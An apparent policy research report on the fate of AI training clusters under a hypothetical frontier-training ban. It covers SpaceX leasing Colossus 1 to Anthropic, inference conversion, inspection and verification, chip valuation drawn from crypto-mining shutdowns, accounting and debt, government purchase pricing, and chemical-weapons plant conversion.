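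xAI had planned to train its best models on Colossus 1 and two other sites together. The other sites were more than 10 miles away, and an aging network caused delays between them, according to people quoted by Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*. The mix of chips made things worse. In a large training run, every chip has to finish a step before the next one begins, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives a reported figure of 11 percent for the share of its chips' theoretical computing power that xAI actually used. Meta and Google typically manage 40 percent or more. At 40 percent, Colossus 1 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 105 days, and at 11 percent in just over a year.

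The mix of chips can't explain most of that gap. Even if every B200 slowed to the speed of an H100, the site would lose only about 46,000 of its 276,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth. The network and the software were probably bigger problems. SpaceX gave up a cluster that performed poorly at training, so a lab with a well-built cluster would lose more by switching it to inference.

On May 6, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would have the site's more than 220,000 chips within the month. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits the same day. Epoch assumes Anthropic was using the site by June 1, and satellite images show no major changes there between February and mid-June. xAI had already moved its main training work to the newer Colossus 2, so SpaceX didn't have to interrupt a run. The chips mostly run inference for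 Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). Neither side could give notice during the first three months. By June the agreements covered about 325,000 chips in Colossus 1 and 2, at a rent of about $5.30 per chip-hour. If Colossus 1 earned half the monthly rent, SpaceX would recover the $12.9 billion that Epoch estimates it cost in 21 months, before electricity and other running costs.

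The two companies have since enlarged the deal, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares SpaceX's June filing with Anthropic's October prospectus. Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion under two agreements that run into 2029. Its spending would reach about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but cannot give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He also said SpaceX might need the computing power back if it became very scarce.

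### What inference needs from a training cluster

Training needs fast links among all the chips in a run. Suppose 100,000 H100s train 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model, with 1,000 chips to each copy. A step covering 60 million tokens takes about nine seconds, and then the copies have to average their adjustments to the parameters. Each chip holds about 2 gigabytes of adjustments and sends about 4 gigabytes to complete the averaging. An H100's link to the rest of a cluster commonly runs at 50 gigabytes a second, so this takes 0.08 seconds. The chips within each copy exchange far more data than that.

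Inference needs fast links only among the chips that share one copy of the model. In early 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek described serving a model with 671 billion parameters on groups of 32 chips that processed customers' prompts and groups of 144 that generated the answers. Little except text has to leave the data center. DeepSeek's whole service generated 168 billion tokens in a day. At about four bytes per token, that is about 8 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection could carry.

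The upper layers of a training network, which join thousands of servers into one machine, are mostly wasted on inference. This wastes fairly little money, because networking typically accounts for perhaps 10 to 20 percent of a cluster's cost and inference still uses the lower layers.

Some of the power equipment also becomes less useful. During training, the chips all compute at once and then all pause to exchange data, so a large site's power draw can jump by tens of megawatts within seconds. xAI installed big Tesla batteries in Memphis partly to smooth these swings. Demand for inference changes more gradually over the day. For example, DeepSeek's service needed 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak.

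The storage that held checkpoints and training data can instead hold intermediate results from earlier prompts, so that the cluster doesn't have to process repeated text again. DeepSeek saved these results to disk, and 56 percent of its input tokens matched something already stored.

One broken chip can halt a training run until the software restarts it from a checkpoint, but in inference it interrupts only the requests on a few servers. If a whole site goes down, however, inference customers notice right away, whereas a lab can shut a training cluster for a day of repairs without anyone outside knowing. A site converted to inference may therefore need more backup power, or a second site that can take over.

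The delay caused by distance from users is rarely a serious problem. A signal takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel by fiber from London to Memphis and back, while a long answer takes many seconds to write. The law can be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their data processed in their own region, and a cluster in Tennessee can't serve a European hospital that has this requirement.

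### Which chips serve large models well

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. If each parameter takes up two bytes, that is about 1.7 × 10^12 parameters, and each needs two operations. A chip working on a single request therefore performs about 3.35 × 10^12 operations a second, although it is capable of 10^15. It has to handle about 300 requests at once before its arithmetic becomes the limit:

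10^15 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 300

Each request also takes up memory, because the chips keep intermediate results for everything in the conversation so far. In Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model these take about half a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 52 gigabytes. DeepSeek's design cut this to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for the same conversation. The amount and speed of a chip's memory thus matter more for writing answers than for training. Nvidia's specifications for the three kinds of chip in Colossus 1 are roughly these:

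| | H100 | H200 | B200 (in a GB200 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1 × 10^15 | 1 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 141 GB | 186 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Memory in that group | 0.64 TB | 1.1 TB | 13.4 TB |

A trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter takes up 1 terabyte. It doesn't fit in a server with eight H100s, so the owner has to spread it over several servers, with slower links between them. It barely fits in a server with eight H200s, which leaves room for two or three long conversations if each takes as much memory as one with Llama. A GB200 rack could hold the model and more than 200 such conversations.

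In 2025 tests of DeepSeek's model, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, got about 2,800 output tokens per second from each H100 and about 13,400 from each chip in a GB200 rack. This is 4.8 times as many, although the newer chip's peak speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Part of the gain came from four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. The newer chips were 3.8 times as fast at reading prompts, which uses the chips much as training does.

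About two-thirds of the chips in Colossus 1 are H100s, the weakest of the three types for large models. They can still process prompts and run smaller models at a reasonable cost, and an owner with many kinds of chips can send each job to the chips that suit it. An excluded lab with only H100s would find it harder to compete in inference.

### Reinforcement learning and the way back to training

The change from training to inference is easy to reverse, because it happens mostly in software. Each night, when customers used its models less, DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training, and each morning it switched them back. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the same kinds of hardware. SpaceX also rents computing power to Reflection AI, which was still training its models when they made the deal in June (Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026)). Leasing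 out a training cluster therefore doesn't guarantee that training there has stopped.

In reinforcement learning, the two uses take place side by side, because the model's attempts at a task are inference. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so if the lab trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP:

2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 percent

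Generation takes up a much larger share of the time than of the computation, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that generation took roughly 60 to 90 percent of the time in each round of their own reinforcement learning. An inspector who walked in at a random moment would therefore usually see chips doing inference. A rule that left generation out of the FLOP count would miss at least a quarter of the computation, and more if the lab discarded many of the attempts.

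The two parts don't need to be in the same building. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Computers in many places had generated the attempts and sent them over the internet to a central cluster, which updated the parameters. A site like Colossus 1, which was hard to join to other sites for pretraining, could generate attempts for a much larger model in the same way.

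Because an owner could undo the conversion so easily, the government would have to rely on continued inspection or on legal conditions.

### What inspectors could tell apart

Inspectors with access to a site could probably recognize a large pretraining run. Thousands of servers would exchange data in regular bursts, the power draw would rise and fall with the bursts, and the site would send customers almost no text. They could also check that the stored model stayed the same from week to week, and rerun a sample of customer requests on their own machines to see whether that model had produced the answers.

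Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips until someone develops tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can do the checking. These mechanisms would allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections, so owners would benefit too.

Slowing the network is a cruder method, but its effect is easy to estimate. In the example with 100,000 H100s, cutting the links to a thousandth of their speed would raise the averaging time from 0.08 to 80 seconds, so a nine-second step would take about 90 seconds. Inference would continue normally if each group of chips that shared a copy of the model kept its fast links. A lab could avoid part of the slowdown by having the copies exchange adjustments less often. Researchers have made this work, but mostly with models far smaller than frontier models.

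A slow network would also leave each group able to train by itself. If well run, at 40 percent of peak speed, 144 H100s would need about 200 days to reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and only two days to reach 10^22, where its approval requirement begins. They would need more than 500 years to reach Forethought's limit of 10^27. Slower links would thus be a fairly strong safeguard for Forethought's limit but a weak one for the MIRI agreement's.

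Inspectors would have much more trouble telling what a model's output was for. Thousands of attempts at a programming task look almost the same whether a customer wants the best program or a lab wants training data. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records showing who was paying, where the answers went, and whether updated parameters kept coming back to the site. Some of those records might be in another country or belong to a customer who had promised confidentiality to others. Even with all of them, inspectors could be fairly sure that a cluster wasn't pretraining a large model but less sure that it wasn't helping to improve one.

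### Science, smaller models and the joint project

Scientific computing would be the easiest alternative to defend in public. Physical simulations, such as those of the climate or of nuclear reactions, often need 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than AI requires. An H100 can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. On paper, the H100s and H200s in Colossus 1 could therefore do about 13 × 10^18 a second, almost five times the peak of El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that led the world rankings in 2025. Real simulations would get much less from the site. Newer AI chips are less suitable, because Nvidia has cut back on 64-bit arithmetic to make room for AI work. The B200 can do about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and its successor, the B300, little more than one trillion.

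Money limits scientific use of the cluster more than the chips' arithmetic does. Anthropic's original rent for 325,000 chips was $15 billion a year, while the US National Science Foundation's budget is about $9 billion. Scientists could use some of the chips at a deep discount, but they couldn't replace a frontier lab as customers unless governments paid.

An excluded lab could also train smaller models on the cluster. At 40 percent of peak speed, Colossus 1 would reach 10^24 FLOP in two and a half hours, so it could complete nearly 3,500 runs of that size in a year, more than any lab needs. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the lab could keep the whole cluster busy with about three runs a year close to that size.

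The joint project might rent the cluster, but it could not simply combine the clusters of several excluded labs into one machine, as xAI learned with sites just over 10 miles apart. Scattered clusters would be more useful for inference, experiments and generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Security could rule out some sites, because a commercial data center might need years of work before a government would trust it with the project's model parameters.

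### Whether inference could absorb the chips

Computing power was in short supply in 2026. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). In June even Google, which makes its own AI chips, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power until mid-2029, and a spokesperson said the deal would help Google meet demand (The Straits Times, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, 2026). The deal covered about 110,000 chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, 2026). A single training cluster that came onto the market in late 2026 would probably have been rented within weeks.

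A ban would free many clusters at once. Anthropic uses only about 27 percent of its computing to serve customers. If a ban stopped nearly all research and the lab moved those chips to inference, its inference capacity would grow to 3.7 times what it is now.

The table shows how long demand would take to catch up under the three levels of ban considered earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent, or $5.4 billion, in the third quarter, and the last two columns assume that it keeps growing by the same percentage or the same dollar amount each quarter.

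| Ban | Share of computing freed | Inference capacity afterward | Wait at 47% a quarter | Wait at $5.4 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 10% | 1.4 times | 2 to 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Middle threshold | 40% | 2.5 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| Low threshold | 73% | 3.7 times | 10 months | 25 months |

The slower pace is more realistic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the third quarter added less revenue than the second, which added $6.8 billion. Much of the growth also came from better models, and a ban would stop new ones. Chips that the labs have already ordered would add to the surplus. But cheaper inference would attract new uses, and Anthropic's usage limits in the spring suggest that existing customers wanted more than they could get. Inference could probably absorb the chips freed by a high threshold easily. Under a low threshold, many of the freed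 chips might stand idle or earn very little for a year or two.

Cape Fear Advisors expect the SpaceX agreements to be the first that Anthropic drops once it has enough long-term capacity, and a ban could make that happen sooner by freeing chips. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provides more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. In June, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power was so scarce. If SpaceX were also excluded from the joint project, it could get Colossus back just when it was no longer allowed to train Grok's successors there.

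## What idle chips are worth: two shutdowns of cryptocurrency mining

What Colossus could earn after a training ban depends on how many other chips lose their main use at the same time. Cryptocurrency mining hardware has lost its main use this way twice. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using miners in September 2022. Owners of Bitcoin machines could ship them abroad, though the machines had no other use. The graphics cards that mined Ethereum had several other uses, but few paid as well.

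### Bitcoin after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers, and the network gives new bitcoins to whoever first finds a valid one. Commercial miners use chips that can do only this calculation. The network's hash rate is the number of guesses that all its machines make each second.

The worldwide hash rate fell 38 percent in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that this was roughly China's share of the total, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off together. The lowest point came on June 27, at 57 exahashes (57 × 10^18 guesses) a second. Daily figures swing widely because finding a valid number is partly luck, so the worst day looks much worse than the month as a whole. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance 2022) reports that the hash rate was back at 194 exahashes a second by December 21, close to its level before the ban, and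 set a record of 248 in February 2022. The recovery took about six months, but new machines contributed to it, so some of the Chinese ones may never have been put to use elsewhere.

Between April and August the American share of mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 and Russia's from 6.8 to 11. These figures overstate how much mining moved, because when a country with 38 percent of the total drops out, an American share of 16.8 percent becomes 27 percent without any new machines. But American mining did grow, from 26 exahashes a second in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Kazakhstan was a less reliable place to mine. Power cuts and a week without internet forced miners there to stop for a time, and the government raised their taxes.

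Some of the machines probably never left China. Reported mining there fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent of the world total in September, which is more capacity than anyone could have built in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept working and hidden their location by routing their traffic through other countries. Miners can split their machines among small sites with their own power supply, but that would be much harder for an owner of 100,000 AI chips.

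The ban hit resale prices within weeks. Harper, in *Bitcoin ASIC Prices Hit Hard In Response to China Ban*, collected prices from hundreds of advertisements and compared them with those of a month before:

| Machine | China | North America | Kazakhstan, Russia and neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S19 Pro (newer) | $6,052 (down 44%) | $7,037 (down 38%) | $9,611 (down 12%) |
| Antminer S9 (older) | $228 (down 40%) | $324 (down 38%) | $408 (down 18%) |

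The price of bitcoin was also falling, so the ban can't explain the whole drop. The differences between regions are more informative. A Chinese owner who could get an S19 Pro to Kazakhstan might have sold it for $3,559 more than at home, before shipping and taxes. Mining stayed legal in North America, but prices there fell almost as far as in China because so many machines were on their way.

Space and electricity were scarcer than machines. Harper found that a machine already running in a mining center sold for more than an idle one, and that some owners sold because they could not find anywhere to plug theirs in. The offline machines were equivalent to at least 500,000 of the newest models, according to The Block's *Secondhand bitcoin miner supply is spiking after China's shutdown orders*. Bitmain, the manufacturer, kept the glut from growing by no longer selling new machines for immediate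 delivery. In July, prices for most popular models rose 10 to 17 percent, helped by a rise in bitcoin's price and by American and Canadian buyers (Harper, in *Bitcoin ASIC Prices Rebound from Yearly Lows*).

Those buyers had good reason to hurry, because Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of coins, about 900 a day at the time, however many machines compete for them. With 38 percent of the machines gone, each of the others earned about 1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.6 times as many coins as before. A training ban would instead reduce what each chip earns from inference, because the training chips would move into that market. Ethereum's smaller rivals had a similar influx of chips a year later.

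### Ethereum's graphics cards

Ethereum's developers had said for years that they would replace mining with a system in which owners of the currency lock up some of it as a deposit and check transactions themselves. They made the change, known as the Merge, on September 15, 2022. About 20 million graphics cards had been mining Ethereum, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. The same outlet tracked average prices for used cards on eBay, later collected in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). The table shows a newer card and an older one that miners particularly liked:

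| Card | October 2021 | August 2022 | September 1–14, 2022 | October 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | $1,666 | $665 | $609 | $562 | $594 |
| AMD RX 5700 XT | $911 | $276 | $218 | $177 | $167 |

The price of the RTX 3080 fell by $1,104 in the year to October 2022, and 91 percent of that fall came before September. Owners had plenty of warning, and many had presumably sold early. But cryptocurrency prices had also collapsed, the pandemic shortage of cards was ending, and Nvidia was about to release a new generation, so card prices alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

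Demand from gamers limited how far prices fell. The RTX 3080's price fell 15 percent between August and October, then rose in November. The older card, which gamers had less reason to buy, fell 36 percent and kept falling.

Many miners first tried other currencies. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power moved to smaller coins at the peak. Five months later at least 12 percent was still there, not far from the 16 percent that the data service Hashrate Index had forecast. These coins had limited rewards to share out, and the dollar reward for a given amount of computation settled at about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid. The remaining 12 percent of mining power therefore earned about 1.5 percent of Ethereum's former payments to miners. Some people kept mining because they expected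 prices to rise, and some used the heat to warm their homes.

Few cards seem to have moved to AI, although ChatGPT appeared only ten weeks after the Merge. The mining company HIVE had 38,000 graphics cards left over. By early 2023 it was renting out some for computing, and 500 of them earned $230,000 in a quarter (CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner Hive Blockchain Touts Privacy of AI Models* (2023)). That is about $5 a day per card, at least ten times what most cards could earn from mining right after the Merge. But HIVE had found this work for only 1.3 percent of its cards. In the following year, computing brought in $3.4 million of the company's $114.5 million revenue, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto Miner HIVE Sees 8% Revenue Growth, Expands into AI Computing*. At the same rate per card, earning $3.4 million would take about 1,850 cards, or 5 percent of the fleet.

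For AI accelerators, which are easy to switch to inference, the main problem would be the rent.

### Three ways to value a chip

After a ban, an owner can rent the chip out for permitted work, sell it to the joint project, or sell it to someone else where export rules allow. The chip is worth the highest of these three figures:

value = max(rental value, project's offer, resale price elsewhere)

The rental value is the income from each remaining year, less running costs. Future income counts for less than money today, so the owner discounts it:

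rental value = sum over years t of [hours rented × (rent − running cost)] ÷ (1 + discount rate)^t

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour before the ban and customers pay for 7,000 hours a year. Electricity, space and staff cost $0.60 an hour. The chip has four years left, the rent falls 25 percent a year as better chips arrive, and the owner discounts future income at 15 percent a year. The rental value is then about $31,000. (Apart from the $3, which is the rate assumed earlier for a training run, these figures are invented.)

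A ban pushes more chips into inference, and the effect on rent depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of −1.5, a 1 percent price cut leads customers to buy about 1.5 percent more. If the elasticity is the same at every price, and capacity doubles, the rent that keeps all the chips busy falls to

2^(1 ÷ −1.5) ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent of its former level. Customers spend 26 percent more in total, but they spread it over twice as many chips. The first-year rent drops from $3 to $1.89, and the chip's rental value from $31,000 to about $15,100. The value falls by half, although the rent falls by only 37 percent, because electricity and space cost as much as before.

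The next table varies both assumptions. The increases of 1.4, 2.5 and 3.7 times are the earlier estimates for Anthropic under a high, middle and low training threshold, applied here to the whole market.

| Inference capacity | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −1.5 | Elasticity −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | rent 71%, value $18,700 | rent 80%, value $22,400 | rent 89%, value $26,400 |
| 2 times | rent 50%, value $9,500 | rent 63%, value $15,100 | rent 79%, value $22,100 |
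| 2.5 times | rent 40%, value $5,600 | rent 54%, value $11,400 | rent 74%, value $19,700 |
| 3.7 times | rent 27%, value $1,300 | rent 42%, value $6,300 | rent 65%, value $15,800 |

In the worst cases the owner switches the chip off early, once the rent no longer covers its running costs. Nobody knows the true elasticity, especially for price changes this large. Bitcoin mining has an elasticity of exactly −1 by design when the reward is counted in coins, because doubling the number of machines halves each machine's share of the same payout. Demand for AI is probably more elastic, because people find new uses for it as it gets cheaper. But finding those uses takes time, so the first few months after a ban could be closer to the left-hand column.

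The chip's value depends nearly as much on two other assumptions, how fast rents fall and what discount rate the owner uses. If the ban also slowed the arrival of better chips, so that rents fell only 10 percent a year, the chip would be worth $21,100 instead of $15,100. If the owner discounted at 40 percent, as HIVE did after the Merge, it would be worth only $10,900. That rate suited HIVE because its income depended on cryptocurrency prices. It would be too high for a chip on a firm contract with a financially sound customer, though perhaps not for one rented by the hour after a ban.

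Selling the chip abroad could bring more than renting it out at home, as it did for Bitcoin miners. But the countries where a chip would fetch the most might be those outside the agreement, and the MIRI agreement presumes that governments will refuse such sales. Suppose a foreign buyer offers $20,000, moving the chip costs the owner $2,000, and there is a 60 percent chance of a license. An owner who is refused can still rent the chip out for $15,100:

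0.6 × $18,000 + 0.4 × $15,100 = $16,840

That is only $1,740 more than renting the chip out now. A rented chip would earn about $750 a month after running costs in the first year after the ban, so if the chip sat idle during the application, the gain would be gone in about ten weeks.

### What the accounts say

Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected working life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if it is expected to last four years, but only $5,000 if it is expected to last eight. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit without any change to the chip itself.

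In June 2026 Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were depreciating hardware over about six years, while Amazon had cut its period from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The investor Michael Burry thinks such periods are much too long, and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

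The chips last for years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud retired one Nvidia model nine years after its launch and Microsoft's retired another after eight. At one American research center, technicians replaced fewer than 1 percent of H100s a year. But a chip that still works can earn little. Zeoli argues that chips make most of their money early, which no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects. In the example above, before any ban, the chip makes 41 percent of its remaining income in the first of its four years, while straight-line depreciation would allot 25 percent to each year.

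Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, considers the companies' estimates reasonable and blames the American accounting rules. Those rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately, and when a company changes its estimate of an asset's life, only its later results change. Both sides of this dispute assume that the chips can keep doing whatever pays best, which would stop being true as soon as a training ban took effect.

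According to HIVE Blockchain Technologies' *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2023), the company cut the expected life of certain graphics cards from four years to two because of the Merge. This added $22.2 million to that year's depreciation. HIVE reduced the stated value of its equipment by another $70.4 million, citing the Merge and falling cryptocurrency prices. It also wrote off $27.3 million of the $35.4 million it had paid in advance for equipment, partly because it doubted the suppliers would deliver. An excluded lab could have similar deposits on chips it no longer wanted.

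The $70.4 million was an impairment, a write-down that a company must make when an asset is worth less than the value recorded in its accounts. Under the international accounting rules that HIVE follows, a company compares the recorded value with the higher of the asset's net sale price and the discounted income from its continued use. This is almost the same calculation as the formula for a chip's value. Under American rules, a company must first add up the future income without discounting it, and it writes the asset down only if this total is below the recorded value.

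Suppose the chip that brings in $15,100 of discounted income after a ban is valued at $18,000 in its owner's accounts. International rules require the owner to write off the $2,900 difference, unless it could sell the chip for more than $15,100. American rules require no write-off, because the chip's undiscounted income, about $19,400, exceeds $18,000. An American lab's accounts could therefore look healthy for some time after a ban had reduced the value of its chips.

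The result of the test also depends on how a company groups its chips, since it applies to the smallest group of assets with its own separate income. Because Anthropic pools its chips, profitable inference might hide losses on the chips it had used for training.

### Debt secured on chips

Lenders have a more direct interest in a chip's resale price. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's computing capacity, which Apollo called the largest private financing ever. The money pays for more than a gigawatt of equipment for training and inference, and the borrower draws it over several years (Apollo (2026)).

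The borrower is a separate company, set up by Apollo, that buys the Broadcom-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Quartz (2026) describes three classes of debt: $6 billion of notes at 1 percentage point above US government bonds, $24 billion at 5.75 percent, and $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent. If Anthropic stops paying and a sale of the chips doesn't raise enough, Broadcom must make up the difference for the first two classes but not the third.

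Suppose Anthropic defaulted while still owing $20 billion on the guaranteed notes and $4.5 billion on the others. If the chips sold for $24.5 billion, everyone would get their money back. If a ban had cut the chips' price to $12 billion, and the guaranteed notes were repaid first, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion on those notes and the holders of the others would lose everything. The same ban that left Anthropic short of money would also lower the price of the chips. The chips are also custom-made, and fewer buyers are set up to use them than Nvidia's.

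Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in its quarterly report, which describes the deal without naming the customer. The exposure grows as the company installs the chips and shrinks as the customer pays rent. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease, so it wouldn't have to sell the chips during a glut. Broadcom made an operating profit of $10.8 billion in the quarter to May 3, so even a loss of the full $29 billion would be less than nine months of operating profit at that rate.

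The interest rates give a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. The unguaranteed notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the $24 billion class. If their holders expected to lose everything in a default and wanted only to match the return on the safer notes, the extra interest would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5 percent a year. Investors usually want something extra for taking a risk, so they probably thought the risk was lower than that. They can't have considered a severe training ban at all likely in the next few years.

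### Buildings and grid connections

Buildings and power connections outlast chips, so they need a separate valuation. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of an AI data center's cost, according to Wallstreetcn. After the Merge, HIVE wrote down its machines but none of its land or buildings. The stated value of its equipment fell from $160 million to $63 million in a year. The stated value of its land and buildings rose from $17 million to $24 million because it kept building.

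Mining companies later found better uses for some of those sites than for the machines in them. HIVE is now refitting a 32-megawatt Bitcoin center in Boden, Sweden, for about 2,000 Nvidia AI chips, according to *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller (2026)). In 2023, the head of Hut 8, another mining company, talked of using its mining infrastructure with "new cards and workloads" (BNN Bloomberg (2023)).

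A site's main advantage is often that it already has power. Miller writes that a new data center can take up to three years to earn anything. If a building with power rents for an assumed $100 per kilowatt a month, a 300-megawatt site that is ready three years sooner than a new one collects

300,000 × $100 × 36 = $1.08 billion

in rent before the new one opens, less its running costs. This advantage shrinks if a ban leaves other data centers half empty. The miners were lucky that AI companies began looking for power just as they had some to spare, and AI companies leaving the market might not find a successor of that size. An owner also has to subtract any minimum payments to the utility, which could make a remote site worth less than nothing.

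### Who sets the price when the project buys

The joint project might rather buy chips that were already running than wait in the manufacturers' queue for new ones. But it could also be the only buyer still allowed to use a large cluster for frontier training, and a sole buyer (a monopsonist) can usually push the price down toward the least the seller will accept.

In the example, the owner would accept anything above $15,100. If the project would have to pay $31,000 for the same capacity elsewhere, any price in between would benefit both sides, and an even split would be about $23,000. Owners have some bargaining power, because only a few clusters are large enough and the project may be in a hurry. But the governments behind the project also write the ban, so they can lower the price. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would cut the chip's rental value from $11,400 to $6,300,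 which could save the project up to $1.5 billion on 300,000 chips. Someone independent of the project should therefore set the price, or at least the method for setting it.

The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar conflict in United States v. Commodities Trading Corp. (1950). In 1944 the War Department had taken about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from the company. The legal price ceiling was 6.63 cents a pound, but the company wanted 22 cents, arguing that it could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. The Court held that the ceiling price was enough. An excluded lab that wanted to be paid for the chance of the ban ending could expect a similar answer.

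Federal policy on buying land is more favorable to owners. Officials are supposed to ignore any change in the land's value that the public project itself caused. If the same principle applied to chips, the lab would get the price from before the ban. It is unclear which approach a court would follow, because the ban and the purchase might come from different laws and the land policy doesn't cover equipment.

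The governments could avoid much of this argument by fixing a method in advance. Suppose the project wants 300,000 chips that are two years old and cost $40,000 each:

| Method | Price per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Market value before the ban | $31,000 | $9.3 billion |
| Cost less depreciation, six-year life | $26,700 | $8.0 billion |
| Cost less depreciation, four-year life | $20,000 | $6.0 billion |
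| Auction among five owners | $18,000 | $5.4 billion |
| Rental value after the ban | $15,100 | $4.5 billion |

Market value before the ban is the fairest measure to owners, but much depends on the valuation date. Most of the fall in graphics card prices came before the Merge, when everyone knew it was coming. A valuation on the last day before a training ban could likewise miss most of the loss, so the date should be earlier than the first serious announcement. But a valuation at the height of a shortage would be too generous. An RTX 3080 bought at the October 2021 price was worth a third as much a year later. Averaging rents over a year or two before the announcement would avoid both problems fairly well.

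Cost less depreciation is easy to check against invoices, and the date hardly affects it. But two labs with identical chips could receive very different prices if one had assumed a longer life for them in its accounts. The project could solve this by applying the same life to every lab's chips, but owners would then argue about that number, as Burry and Nadella do now.

In an auction, owners would state the lowest price they would take, and the project would accept the lowest offers. For example, five owners might each have one cluster of 100,000 chips and be willing to accept $12,000, $14,000, $16,000, $18,000 and $22,000 per chip. If the project needs three clusters, it pays every winner the lowest rejected offer, $18,000 per chip. An owner with a single cluster gains nothing by exaggerating, because a winner's own offer doesn't set the price it receives. But if one company owned both the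 third and the fourth cluster, it could ask almost $22,000 per chip for the fourth and raise the price it receives for the third. If the project needed all five clusters, the owners would not have to compete.

Auctions work better with many sellers, as in those Germany used to pay coal plants to close. There might be too few excluded labs and suppliers for this, and their clusters might be too different. The project could hold an auction for ordinary capacity. For any large cluster with no real competitor, it could pay an appraised price based on rents before the announcement. Neither method would settle whether owners could also claim damages for the ban itself.

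A lab that leases its chips would receive none of the purchase money. If the project bought the chips in the Apollo deal, the payment would go to the company that owns them and then to its lenders. Anthropic would benefit only if the sale also ended its lease, so it would need to take part in the negotiations.

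## Converting chemical weapons plants to civilian use

A lab that can't sell its cluster to the joint project will look for other lawful uses for it, and governments will need conditions that keep the lab from using the cluster for frontier training again. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, set similar conditions for plants that had made chemical weapons. Its members had to destroy these plants but could ask to convert some to civilian use instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the converted plants.

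### The procedure

A government may request to convert a chemical weapons plant only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", according to the treaty text in FAS's *Article V*. OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a technical annex, sets out the steps.

A government first declared every plant that had made chemical weapons since January 1, 1946, along with its owners, location and yearly capacity. If the plant still stood, the government also listed its buildings, specialized equipment and spare parts. It also had to report any production equipment it had sent abroad or received from other countries.

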